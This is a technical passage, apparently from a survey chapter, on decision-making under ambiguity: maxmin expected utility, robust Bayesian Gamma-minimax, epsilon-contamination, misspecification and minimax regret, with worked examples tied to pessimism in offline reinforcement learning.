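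With more states, Gilboa and Schmeidler use a theorem about separating convex sets. For each act, they find a prior under which that act's expected utility equals its $V$ and every other act's expected utility is at least its own $V$. The set $C$ consists of these priors, their averages and the limits of those averages.

In the two-state case, the ends of the range can be worked out from how the agent values bets, without any data about the models. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 20 units of utility for certain and a bet worth 100 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, and that it also values the opposite bet at 20. Its set of priors then runs from $p = 0.2$ to $p = 0.8$, where $p$ is the probability of model 1.

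### Mixing as a hedge

For an agent that admits every $p$ from 0 to 1, those two bets, $(100, 0)$ and $(0, 100)$, each have a worst case of 0, like the two arms in the coin-toss example. An even mixture of them is worth 50 whatever $p$ is, because mixing replaces unknown odds with known ones. A Bayesian with $p = 0.5$ values both bets and the mixture at 50, so it has no reason to mix.

Gilboa and Marinacci use a similar pair of acts to argue against full independence. Suppose someone knows nothing about the state and is therefore indifferent between $f$ and $g$. Mixing both sides evenly with $g$ should then preserve the indifference, which gives

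$$\tfrac12 f + \tfrac12 g \;\sim\; \tfrac12 g + \tfrac12 g = g.$$

But the left-hand side has known odds and $g$ doesn't. An act can hedge against another act's uncertainty but not its own. They also cite a result that a maxmin agent has only one prior if and only if it is always indifferent between $g$ and an even mixture of $g$ with an equally good act. So a maxmin agent with several priors, unlike a Bayesian, strictly prefers some such mixture.

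The timing of the coin toss can matter. If the agent tosses the coin first and then reconsiders, it holds a single bet with a worst case of 0. It benefits from the hedge only if it judges the mixture as a whole, as a learner does when it commits to a randomised policy. Laeven and Stadje replace this preference for randomising with a preference for diversifying, where the agent combines the bets to get 50 units of utility in either state without a coin toss.

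### Where Ellsberg's choices fit

Ellsberg's typical respondent prefers bet I (red) to bet II (black), and bet IV (black or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow). To see which axiom these choices break, let $Y$ be a bet that pays 100 dollars on yellow only, and let $O$ be a bet that never pays anything. An even mixture of I and $Y$ gives a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars if the ball is red or yellow. An even mixture of III and $O$ gives exactly the same. Similarly, II mixed with $Y$ is the same act as IV mixed with $O$. Full independence therefore leads from the first preference to the opposite of the second:

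$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{I} \succ \text{II} \;&\Rightarrow\; \tfrac12\text{I} + \tfrac12 Y \succ \tfrac12\text{II} + \tfrac12 Y \\
&\Rightarrow\; \tfrac12\text{III} + \tfrac12 O \succ \tfrac12\text{IV} + \tfrac12 O \;\Rightarrow\; \text{III} \succ \text{IV}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Certainty independence is enough for the last implication, because $O$ is constant. It doesn't cover the first, because $Y$ pays in some states and not in others. A maxmin agent that admits every composition of the urn reverses its preference after mixing with $Y$. The lowest winning probability is then 1/6 for the mixture with I and 1/3 for the mixture with II. The yellow and black balls total exactly sixty, so the bet on yellow hedges the bet on black but not the bet on red.

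The agent makes these choices if its set of priors includes one that gives black a probability below one third and another that gives yellow a probability below one third, so it doesn't have to consider every composition of the urn possible. Ellsberg's choices are therefore evidence that the agent has more than one prior, but very little evidence of how many it has.

### Maxmin on the three options

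In the three-option example, maxmin compares the lowest expected utility of each option over the admissible values of $p$, the probability of model 1:

| Admissible $p$ | Familiar | Novel | Defer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 35 | 0 | 45 | Defer |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 42 | 20 | 45 | Defer |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 45.5 | 30 | 45 | Familiar |

None of the options does better under model 2 than under model 1, so only the lower end of the range matters. The agent switches from Defer to Familiar when the lower end passes 2/7, and to Novel when it passes 7/13. The ambiguity-neutral agent has the same thresholds, and within this table a maxmin agent chooses exactly like a Bayesian who holds the lowest admissible $p$. The ranges 0.3 to 0.31 and 0.3 to 1 therefore lead to the same choice. The theorem can identify a unique set only because it assumes a ranking of all possible acts, including bets that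 nobody will ever offer the agent.

Mixing doesn't help here either, because all three options are at their worst under the same model. It would help if the agent could also take a bet worth 0 under model 1 and 100 under model 2. With every $p$ admissible, the new bet has a worst case of 0, as Novel does, but an even mixture of the two is worth 50 under both models. The agent therefore prefers tossing a coin between them to deferring for 45, even though it would refuse either one alone.

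Completeness also affects the result. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010), Gilboa, Marinacci, Schmeidler and Fabio Maccheroni use one set of priors for two rankings. The stricter ranking puts $f$ above $g$ only if $f$ does at least as well under every prior in the set, and the other is maxmin. With $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, Familiar does better than Defer under every prior, but whether it does better than Novel depends on the prior. The stricter ranking therefore doesn't rank Familiar against Novel, while maxmin puts Familiar higher. With $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the better option in every pair depends on the prior, so the choice of Defer depends entirely on the worst-case rule.

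### What the theorem lends to offline learning

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, list the theorem among the arguments for choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound. They argue that if the user's preferences follow the axioms, the algorithm must choose pessimistically. They also say that pessimism still lacked a purely statistical justification.

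For a given dataset, the learner described earlier, which plans for the worst of the models that fit its data, is formally a maxmin agent whose set $C$ contains every prior on the models it has kept. This is because averaging over models can never give less than the lowest value among them, so the minimum over all priors on those models equals the minimum over the models themselves. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) gives an algorithm of this type, in which a constraint based on the data determines which models remain.

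Other algorithms fit maxmin expected utility less directly. Ni and colleagues show that methods that use only recorded actions to estimate the next state's value are equivalent to taking a worst case over a particular set of models, even though they never construct that set. Methods that subtract a penalty for uncertainty correspond to a softer worst case, for which economists have weaker axioms.

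But the axioms don't favour pessimism over neutrality. Full independence implies certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, so an ordinary Bayesian satisfies all six axioms with a set containing a single prior. The conditional argument from Xiao and colleagues is therefore too strong. A user who accepts the axioms must use some closed, convex set of priors, and pessimism follows only if the set has more than one member. The proof doesn't establish whether anyone ought to accept the axioms.

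The main mismatch is that Gilboa and Schmeidler's set summarises an agent's preferences, while a learning algorithm calculates its set from data. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, object to reading the theorem's set as the agent's information, because the 1989 model doesn't include that information. They add it as a set of probabilities that the evidence allows, and use a separate function to select the subset over which the agent takes the worst case. The agent is as pessimistic as the evidence permits if the function selects the whole set, and maximises expected utility if it selects a single prior.

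In one version of their theory, the selected set is the evidence set scaled towards its centre by a factor $\varepsilon$, which measures the agent's aversion to imprecise information. Suppose the evidence allows any $p$ from 0 to 1. An agent with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ uses the range 0.2 to 0.8 and defers, while one with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ uses 0.3 to 0.7 and takes Familiar. Both agents have the same evidence and satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

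Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested reading their set either as an extension of Bayesian belief or as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. On the statistical reading, the theorem bears on the worst-case rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950. This reading is closer to offline learning, but it makes the rule much harder to defend. Gilboa and Marinacci write that assuming the worst of every distribution compatible with the evidence "seems almost paranoid". They answer that the set reflects taste as well as information, so an agent may know that $p$ lies in a wide range and act on a narrower one. Someone who says the set is a confidence region can't give that answer. Nehring (2016) argues more generally that a representation theorem redescribes behaviour and doesn't explain it, so the formula is weak evidence about what the agent believes.

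A learner using a confidence region either keeps or drops each model, so with two models the only possible probability ranges are the whole interval from 0 to 1 and the single points 0 and 1. A range such as 0.3 to 0.7 would require information about the relative plausibility of the surviving models, which the region doesn't contain. If both models survive, this learner must choose Defer.

The size of the region comes from a tolerated error rate. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, include every model whose predicted frequencies are within a distance $\rho$ of the recorded ones. They prove that the chance of overestimating a policy's long-run average reward falls exponentially, roughly as $e^{-\rho T}$ for a record of $T$ steps. Their estimate is the least conservative of those whose error chance falls at least that fast. To keep the chance near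 5 per cent, a designer would set $\rho$ to about $3/T$. This is a principled way to size the region, but someone still has to choose the error rate, and the axioms don't help with that choice.

Two maxmin agents with identical data can make different decisions if they use different rates. Suppose arm B in the earlier two-arm example has 50 records instead of 25. With $\delta = 0.05$, the lower bounds are 0.46 for A and 0.42 for B, so the learner picks A. With $\delta = 0.2$, the bounds are 0.493 and 0.497, so the learner picks B.

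The theorem also concerns a single ranking at a single time, so it gives no rule for revising the set of priors when data arrive. Gilboa and Marinacci describe two extreme rules. Full Bayesian updating, the standard method, updates every prior in the set, including those that predicted the evidence very badly. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability. A confidence region falls between these extremes, because it drops only the models that fit the data badly enough. In 2011 Gilboa and Marinacci knew of no axioms for an intermediate rule.

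Suppose new data are nine times as likely under model 1 as under model 2. Full Bayesian updating moves the range from 0.2–0.8 to about 0.69–0.97, and the agent switches from Defer to Novel. But a range of 0 to 1 stays the same, because Bayes' rule leaves a prior of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged. An agent with that range keeps choosing Defer however strongly the data favour model 1, as long as model 2 remains possible. A learner with a confidence region would eventually drop model 2 and choose Novel.

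## Robust Bayesian analysis: choosing with a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler deduce a set of priors from an agent's preferences. Statisticians usually start with the set, which they base on what they know about the problem, and then use it to draw inferences from data or decide which option to take.

### From Wald to Berger

Wald described a statistical procedure as a decision rule $\delta$, which assigns an action to every dataset the statistician might see. If model $\theta$ is true, the rule has an average loss $R(\theta,\delta)$ over the datasets that this model would produce. Wald's minimax rule is the one whose average loss under its worst model is smallest:

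$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{\theta}\,R(\theta,\delta).$$

If loss is utility with the sign reversed, minimizing the maximum loss over models is the same as maximizing the minimum utility (maxmin). According to a University of St Andrews biography of Wald, the idea appears in his first paper on decision problems, well before his 1950 book set out the general theory.

Wald's criterion does not consider how likely the models are. Suppose one rule loses 10 under a far-fetched model and 1 under every other, while a second rule loses 9 under all of them. Wald's criterion favours the second. In 1952 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as limiting the worst-case loss and changing the objective to a blend of the expected loss under a prior and the worst-case loss. In the three-option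 example, an engineer who gives model 1 a probability of 0.6 would normally take Novel, but one who also insists on at least 30 under either model takes Familiar.

Herbert Robbins suggested replacing the single prior with a family of plausible priors, written Γ. This work became a branch of Bayesian robustness theory in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage for Signals with Low SNR* (Vimalajeewa, DasGupta and colleagues, 2023). James Berger, a leading figure in that field, defines it in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

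### Reporting a range, or choosing by its worst end

A statistician can use Γ simply to report how far a conclusion moves as the prior varies. Suppose an expert believes that some quantity is equally likely to be positive or negative, and has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1. A normal distribution with variance 2.19 fits this description, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. A measurement with normal noise of standard deviation 1 then gives these estimates:

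| Measurement | Estimate, normal prior | Estimate, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| 4.5 | 3.09 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 6.87 | 9.80 |

The choice of prior has little effect when the measurement is 2 but a large effect when it is 10, and few experts could say which prior has the right tails. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the effect of the prior across whole classes of priors by finding the range of posterior probabilities that a class allows.

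Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's standard that a good answer should roughly match the Bayesian answer for any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data. The two engineers who put $p$, the probability of model 1, at 0.5 and 0.6 come close to meeting this standard. They disagree about whether to take Familiar or Novel, but under either prior, both choices are within 4 units of the best expected utility. If $p$ could be as low as 0.1, Novel would fall up to 35 units short of the best, and a robust Bayesian would go back and try to narrow the range of $p$.

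Sometimes nobody can narrow the range and someone still has to act. The Γ-minimax rule then picks the decision rule with the best worst-case expected result over the class. In terms of utility, where $U(\delta,\pi)$ is the expected utility of rule $\delta$ when the models have prior $\pi$, the rule solves

$$\max_{\delta}\,\min_{\pi\in\Gamma}\,U(\delta,\pi).$$

Γ-minimax is ordinary Bayesian choice when Γ contains only one prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that it becomes Wald's rule when Γ contains every prior. Its formula is the same as Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

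### Contaminating a prior

A popular class starts with a base prior $\pi_0$ and allows for some error in it. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, defines the ε-contamination class as

$$\Gamma = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\,\varphi \,:\, \varphi\in\Phi\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the assessed amount of error in the base prior and $\Phi$ is a set of possible contaminations. Take $\Phi$ to be all priors. Expected utility is an average, so an option $d$ is worth

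$$(1-\varepsilon)\,U(d,\pi_0) + \varepsilon\,U(d,\varphi).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\varphi$. The second is smallest when $\varphi$ puts all its weight on the model in which $d$ does worst. The worst case over the class is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,U(d,\pi_0) + \varepsilon\,\min_{\theta}U(d\mid\theta),$$

which is the same kind of blend that Hodges and Lehmann had proposed.

In the three-option example with a base prior of $p = 0.5$, Familiar scores $52.5 - 17.5\varepsilon$, Novel scores $50 - 50\varepsilon$, and Defer always scores 45:

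| ε | Familiar | Novel | Defer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5 | 50 | 45 | Familiar |
| 0.2 | 49 | 40 | 45 | Familiar |
| 0.4 | 45.5 | 30 | 45 | Familiar |
| 0.6 | 42 | 20 | 45 | Defer |
| 1 | 35 | 0 | 45 | Defer |

Familiar and Defer tie at $\varepsilon = 3/7$, or about 0.43, and Defer wins above that. A designer can therefore ask whether the base prior is more than 43 per cent unreliable.

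The answer depends on what ε measures. For Pericchi, it measures error. The doctoral thesis *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Epsilon-Contaminated Classes (Unimodal)* similarly argues that people can realistically state their prior information only as a class of priors. On this view, more careful questioning should shrink the class. Gajdos and colleagues' ε gives the same ranges of $p$ in this example, but it measures an attitude, which more questioning needn't change.

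The full contamination class fits the first view rather badly. With ε at 0.4, it includes priors that move 40% of the probability onto a single model that nobody believes. Pericchi distinguishes a class of reasonable priors, each of which someone could hold, from a reasonable class of priors, where only the range as a whole has to make sense. Statisticians who want a class of reasonable priors often restrict the contaminations, for example to symmetric distributions with one peak. Even then, difficulty in stating a prior is a good reason to report a range, but not to act on its worst end. Acting on the worst end needs a separate argument, and aversion to ambiguity is the obvious candidate.

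### Least favourable priors

Γ-minimax is often closer to ordinary Bayesian choice than it looks. Imagine a game in which the agent picks a decision rule and an opponent picks a prior from Γ to hurt it. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order of play makes no difference:

$$\max_{\delta}\min_{\pi\in\Gamma}U(\delta,\pi) \;=\; \min_{\pi\in\Gamma}\max_{\delta}U(\delta,\pi) \;=\; V.$$

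Let $\delta^*$ be the cautious rule, and let $\pi^*$ be the prior that achieves the minimum on the right, which statisticians call least favourable. Then

$$V = \min_{\pi\in\Gamma}U(\delta^*,\pi) \;\le\; U(\delta^*,\pi^*) \;\le\; \max_{\delta}U(\delta,\pi^*) = V.$$

All of these must be equal, so no rule does better than $\delta^*$ under $\pi^*$. A Bayesian with that prior could make the same choices as the cautious agent. This also makes it easier to check that no other rule dominates $\delta^*$.

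The theorem usually needs randomisation. For the earlier pair of bets worth $(100, 0)$ and $(0, 100)$, with every $p$ admissible, the left side of the equation is 0 without a coin toss and the right side is 50. With a coin toss, both sides are 50 and the least favourable prior is $p = 0.5$. But each bet alone is also optimal under that prior, so an agent that finds $\pi^*$ and then picks any best response to it may choose a single bet, whose worst case is 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn about this, and show that the theorem holds for learning agents with finitely many models, a finite number of steps and randomised policies. *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions* (Lehmann, 1952) proved that least favourable priors exist under weaker conditions than Wald's when there are finitely many decisions. They typically don't exist in unbounded problems, such as Vimalajeewa and colleagues'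 example of estimating a normal mean that could be any number.

Least favourable priors, where they exist, can be strange. Suppose you will toss a coin $n$ times and estimate its chance of heads, with squared error as your loss. The least favourable prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\sqrt{n}/2$. Its mean is one half, and its standard deviation falls from about 0.15 for 100 tosses to about 0.05 for 10,000. A person who held this prior would be surer that the coin is nearly fair merely because they planned to toss it more often.

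Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, explain why the least favourable distribution depends on the task. Under broad conditions, it is the distribution for which the lowest achievable expected loss is highest. If the task is to forecast an outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, this is the distribution with maximum entropy, the most spread-out one that the constraints allow. Other losses lead to other distributions. In the three-option example with every $p$ admissible, any $p$ up to 2/7 is least favourable, but an even split is not.

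The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952 that people should judge the worst-case prior like any other prior. Hansen and Sargent agree that it deserves inspection, but they don't treat it as a belief, since it changes with the utility function and the available options. If inspection shows that the agent behaves as though an absurd prior were true, its designer can look for the member of Γ that causes this and consider removing it.

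Some classes fail this test immediately. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that an opponent with unrestricted priors can choose an environment where every reward is zero. Every policy then has the same worst case, so the criterion can't rank them. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) notes a milder version of the problem in economic policy, where worst-case loss is sensitive to a term that doesn't depend on the policy. Suppose an extra 50 units arrive under model 2 whatever the agent does. Familiar becomes $(70, 85)$, Novel $(100, 50)$ and Defer $(45, 95)$. With every $p$ admissible, the agent switches from Defer to Familiar, though its action has no effect on the bonus. A Bayesian doesn't switch, because the bonus raises the expected value of every option by the same amount. Both papers address these problems by measuring regret instead of raw loss. In Kleine Buening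 and colleagues' experiments with 16 possible environments, the resulting policies had much lower worst-case regret than policies that were optimal for a uniform prior.

### Ways to build the set

Someone has to specify a learning agent's set of priors in code. Contamination needs only a base prior and a number, ε, and has the attractive property that surprising data make the agent more cautious. Suppose ε is 0.1, the base prior gave the observed data a probability of 1 per cent, and some model on the list gave them 50 per cent. After updating, the contamination can carry up to $0.05/(0.05+0.009)$ of the total weight, or about 85 per cent. Pericchi notes more generally that such classes become less precise when the data conflict with the prior.

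A divergence ball contains every distribution within some distance of a baseline. Hansen and Sargent often use relative entropy, which for a prior $\pi$ and a baseline $\pi_0$ is $\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\log\big(\pi(\theta)/\pi_0(\theta)\big)$. In the two-model example, a radius of about 0.082 around $p = 0.5$ gives the range 0.3 to 0.7, the same as contamination with ε at 0.4. With more models, the two can differ widely. If the baseline gives some catastrophe a probability of 0.1 per cent, contamination can raise it to about 40 per cent, but the ball can raise it only to about 3 per cent. Using the ball therefore means assuming that the baseline is roughly right about which models are far-fetched, and any model with a baseline probability of zero keeps that probability throughout the ball.

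A confidence region keeps every model that fits the data well enough and assumes no prior. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) describes the standard version, a ball around the estimated transition probabilities that is large enough to contain the true ones in, say, 95 per cent of datasets. This method assumes that the samples come from fixed transition probabilities. The ball's size grows with the number of states, so the method can be very conservative in large problems.

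To build a credible region, an agent updates a prior on the data and keeps a set of models with, say, 95 per cent of the resulting probability. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) reports that such regions can be much less conservative when the prior is informative, though they take more computation. But the prior then helps determine which models the region includes. Suppose the data fit models 1 and 2 equally well and the prior gives model 1 a probability of 0.96. A 95 per cent credible region can drop model 2 without any evidence against it, while a confidence region would treat the two alike.

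In this situation, econometricians can keep a single prior for whatever the data can inform and allow every prior for the rest. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives the example of a policy that researchers have studied in one population and a government wants to use in another. The effects in the two populations differ by at most a known amount, but the actual difference can't be learned from data on the first, so the decision-maker can use one prior for the effect in the study and all priors for the difference. (Lim's main concern is whether to apply the worst case before or after seeing the data, which can lead to different choices.) In the three-option example, the data carry no information about $p$, so this method allows every value from 0 to 1 and the agent defers. Of the methods described here, this one seems to reflect most accurately what can and can't be learned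 from a fixed dataset, though it still takes the list of models as given.

### When the true model is missing

Suppose an agent has two models of a coin, one with a 30 per cent chance of heads and one with 60 per cent, and it allows each model any prior probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The coin is actually fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, every prior in the set gives the 60 per cent model a probability of at least 99.7 per cent. The agent's ambiguity has almost disappeared, but it is now nearly certain of a false model, and more data of the same kind would make it more certain.

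Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, trace the difficulty to Wald's assumption that the true model is in the set. They call an agent that simply applies maxmin to its models "misspecification neutral", because it acts as though one of them were correct. Their alternative also considers distributions $p$ outside the set $Q$ of models, with a penalty for distance. In the version with relative entropy $R$, an option $f$ is worth

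$$\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \lambda\min_{q\in Q}R(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}.$$

A small $\lambda$ means a strong fear that all the models are wrong, and an infinite $\lambda$ recovers plain maxmin. Suppose the agent has one model, under which an option pays 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Plain maxmin values the option at 90. With $\lambda = 50$ its value is about 75, so the agent would rather have 80 for certain. But relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome the model rules out, so this version gives no protection against outcomes that all the models rule out.

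Concern that the set omits the true model can matter even for an agent that is already very pessimistic. Maselli (2025), in *Misspecification Averse Preferences*, discusses an earlier result about a seller who sets the price with the best worst-case profit over a set of possible demand patterns. An arbitrarily small change to the set can reduce the guaranteed profit to zero. For example, if buyers in every model will pay exactly 10, the seller charges 10 and sells nothing when the true figure is 9.99. Maselli shows that even slight concern about misspecification prevents this collapse.

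An agent may learn nothing if its set of priors is so large that the truth must be inside. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, argue that learning and robustness are to some degree opposed. If every model in a class has to give the observed data nearly the same probability, the conclusions are stable because the data can barely change them. As this requirement is relaxed, the data affect the conclusions more, but the conclusions also become sensitive to small differences between priors.

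## Minimax regret: comparing each choice with the best available

Under the worst-case rules described so far, a 50-unit bonus to every option under model 2 can change the agent's choice from Defer to Familiar. This can't happen if the agent scores each option by its shortfall from the best option under the same model, because the bonus raises both by the same amount. Decision theorists call this shortfall "regret". Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

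### Savage's reading of Wald

The rule comes from a review of Wald's 1950 book, Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. If $U(a\mid\theta)$ is the expected utility of option $a$ under model $\theta$, the regret of $a$ is

$$G(a,\theta) = \max_{a'} U(a'\mid\theta) - U(a\mid\theta),$$

and the rule minimises $\max_\theta G(a,\theta)$. Wald's loss function was zero for the correct decision under each model, which fits this definition. Other readers took loss to be income with the sign reversed, which turns Wald's rule into maxmin.

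Savage thought that second reading was indefensible because it can make a person ignore everything except one dire model. Suppose Bold pays 100 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, while Timid pays 10 and 1. A maxmin agent picks Timid because it guarantees at least 1. Suppose the agent can also use a free test that identifies the true model 99 per cent of the time. Following the test earns 99.1 on average under model 1 but only 0.99 under model 2, so the maxmin agent ignores it and always picks Timid. The agent would also ignore any other test that sometimes wrongly points to model 1. An agent that minimises its largest regret uses the test, because following it has a largest regret of 0.9, against 90 for always picking Timid.

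In the three-option example, the best payoff is 100 under model 1 and 45 under model 2:

| Option | Regret, model 1 | Regret, model 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Novel | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Defer | 55 | 0 | 55 |

Minimax regret picks Familiar, whereas maxmin over both models picks Defer. Deferring is safe in absolute terms, but it yields 55 units less than the best available choice if model 1 is true.

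Randomising helps a minimax-regret agent here, although it doesn't help a maxmin agent with the same table. If the agent takes Familiar with probability $q$ and Novel otherwise, its regret is $30q$ under model 1 and $45 - 35q$ under model 2. These are equal at $q = 9/13$, or about 0.69, where the largest regret is about 20.8. The least favourable prior for regret is $p = 7/13$, where an ambiguity-neutral agent is indifferent between Familiar and Novel.

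In *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, Parmigiani (1992) disputes Savage's claim that regret escapes the objection, and gives an example in which minimax regret is what Savage called ultrapessimistic but the minimax rule for negative income is not. To see how minimax regret could lead an agent to refuse information, suppose option A has regrets of 0, 100 and 0 under three models, and option B has regrets of 100, 0 and 90. A test can reveal whether model 3 is true but can't separate models 1 and 2. Choosing between the options with a fair coin limits the expected regret to 50, and the test can't lower that maximum. The agent will therefore pay nothing for the test, even though it would cut the expected regret under model 3 from 45 to 0.

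Savage defended the rule for use by groups. He held that one person always has some probability for each state and should maximise expected utility. A committee whose members hold different priors has no single prior, but it can look for the option that no member considers much worse than their own favourite. The two engineers who put $p$ at 0.5 and 0.6 would settle on Novel, because the first considers it 2.5 units worse than their favourite, while the second considers Familiar 4 units worse than theirs. Savage later lost faith in minimax rules in general, and the 1971 preface to his *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) lists them among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics.

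### What the axioms give up

In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor compared rules of this kind by asking which changes to a table of payoffs could affect the choice. Three of his conditions separate the main candidates:

| Rule | Fixed bonus under one model | New option added | One model split into identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice |
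| Maxmin | Can change the choice | No effect | No effect |
| Minimax regret | No effect | Can change the choice | No effect |

The column for new options is about how the rule ranks the old ones. Equal probabilities cause a problem when model 1 is split into two copies with the same payoffs. Its total probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent switches from Familiar to Novel, although it has learned nothing. A rule that treats the models symmetrically and meets some standard conditions must use equal probabilities to pass the first two tests, so no such rule passes all three.

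Minimax regret also keeps the full independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had to weaken. If the agent mixes every option with the same act $h$, giving the original options weight $\alpha$, all payoffs under a given model are multiplied by $\alpha$ and shifted by the same amount. The shift cancels when regret is calculated, so every regret is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the choice stays the same whatever $h$ is.

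As a result, minimax regret can't reproduce Ellsberg's typical choices, so although it responds to ambiguity, it isn't ambiguity aversion in his sense. Bet II's chance of winning exceeds bet I's by $b - r$, where $b$ and $r$ are the probabilities of black and red, and bet IV's exceeds bet III's by the same amount. The regrets in the two pairs are therefore identical, and an agent that strictly prefers I to II must also prefer III to IV. If every composition of the urn is possible, each bet has a largest regret of 1/3 and the agent is indifferent within both pairs.

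Savage's rule uses no probabilities for the models. Takashi Hayashi's 2008 axioms allow a set of priors, and the agent minimises its largest expected regret over that set. In the three-option example, the expected regrets are $10 + 20p$ for Familiar, $45(1-p)$ for Novel and $55p$ for Defer. The agent's choice now depends on both ends of the range of $p$. If the range is 0.4 to 0.5, it takes Familiar, and if the range is 0.4 to 1, it takes Novel. A maxmin agent takes Familiar in both cases because it considers only the lower end.

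Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brings these accounts into one framework. His axioms describe which options an agent chooses from each menu, because no single ranking could describe an agent whose ranking of options changes with the menu. He also uses such changes to detect ambiguity. If an agent has a single prior, an option's expected regret is a fixed number minus its expected utility, so the menu does not affect how the agent ranks two options. A ranking that changes with the menu is therefore evidence that the agent has more than one prior, much as a strict preference for mixing is evidence of this in a maxmin agent.

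### An unchosen option that changes the choice

Adding a fourth option to the example, one that pays 0 under model 1 and 95 under model 2, raises the best payoff under model 2 from 45 to 95. The largest regrets become 60 for Familiar, 95 for Novel, 55 for Defer and 100 for the new option, so the agent now defers. An option the agent doesn't take has reversed its choice between two others whose payoffs haven't changed.

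The agent would also reject Defer in a choice between it and any one of the other options in this menu, even though it picks Defer from all four. The maximum regrets in these pairs are 25 for Defer and 10 for Familiar, 55 for Defer and 45 for Novel, and 50 for Defer and 45 for the new option.

Pairwise choices can form a cycle, so they don't always produce a ranking. *The Foundations of Statistics* lists this among the objections to the minimax rule. Suppose three options yield (30, 30, 0), (10, 40, 10) and (20, 20, 20) under three models. The agent picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. In each pair, the chosen option has a largest regret of 10, and the rejected one has a largest regret of 20.

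Herman Chernoff argued in 1954 that such behaviour disqualifies the rule. He thought that if Familiar is better than Defer, adding an option that nobody wants shouldn't reverse that ranking. A practical worry is that anyone who can add options to the menu can steer the agent.

Defenders answer that the new option is relevant because it shows that 95 units are attainable under model 2, so taking Familiar there would waste 60 units instead of 10. Adding an option that isn't the best under any model never raises the regret of the others. The defenders' answer is good for an agent whose overseers will judge it by what it could have achieved. It is weaker if only the outcomes matter, since Familiar and Defer lead to the same outcomes as before. A learning algorithm's menu is the set of policies it can represent, so enlarging the neural network might change how the algorithm ranks the policies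 it could already represent.

The switch to Defer also depends on the agent not being allowed to randomise. If it can randomise, it takes Familiar about 77 per cent of the time and the new option otherwise, which limits its regret to about 46. Adding the new option still removes Novel from the mixture, but the agent now sometimes takes the new option itself.

### Return or regret in offline learning

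If the model is known, maximising a policy's return is the same as minimising its regret, because regret equals a constant minus return. Jiang and Xie point out that the two objectives can differ when a learner takes a worst case over models. They give a bandit example in which two arms have the same worst-case regret but different lower bounds. For instance, one arm's mean might lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other's between 0.2 and 0.8. A learner that maximises worst-case return picks the first arm because its lower bound is higher. But either arm could fall 0.4 short of the other, so both have a worst-case regret of 0.4, and choosing between them by a coin toss halves the largest expected regret to 0.2.

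The difference can remove pessimism altogether. In the earlier two-arm example, arm A's mean is between 0.46 and 0.74 and arm B's is between 0.26 and 1.34. Picking A risks a regret of up to 0.88 and picking B risks up to 0.48, so minimax regret picks B, the arm with only 25 records. With two arms and intervals centred on the averages, the arm with the smaller largest possible regret is always the one with the higher average, so minimax regret makes the same choice as the greedy method.

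With many arms it does better. In the example with a hundred worthless arms, picking the luckiest one typically risks a regret of about 7.4, because that arm may be terrible while another barely sampled arm is excellent. Picking the well-sampled arm risks about 5.9. Minimax regret avoids the trap here, but it still counts every opportunity that the data can't rule out as a possible loss. (Theorists also use minimax regret to compare whole learning algorithms before any data arrive, which is a separate use of the idea.)

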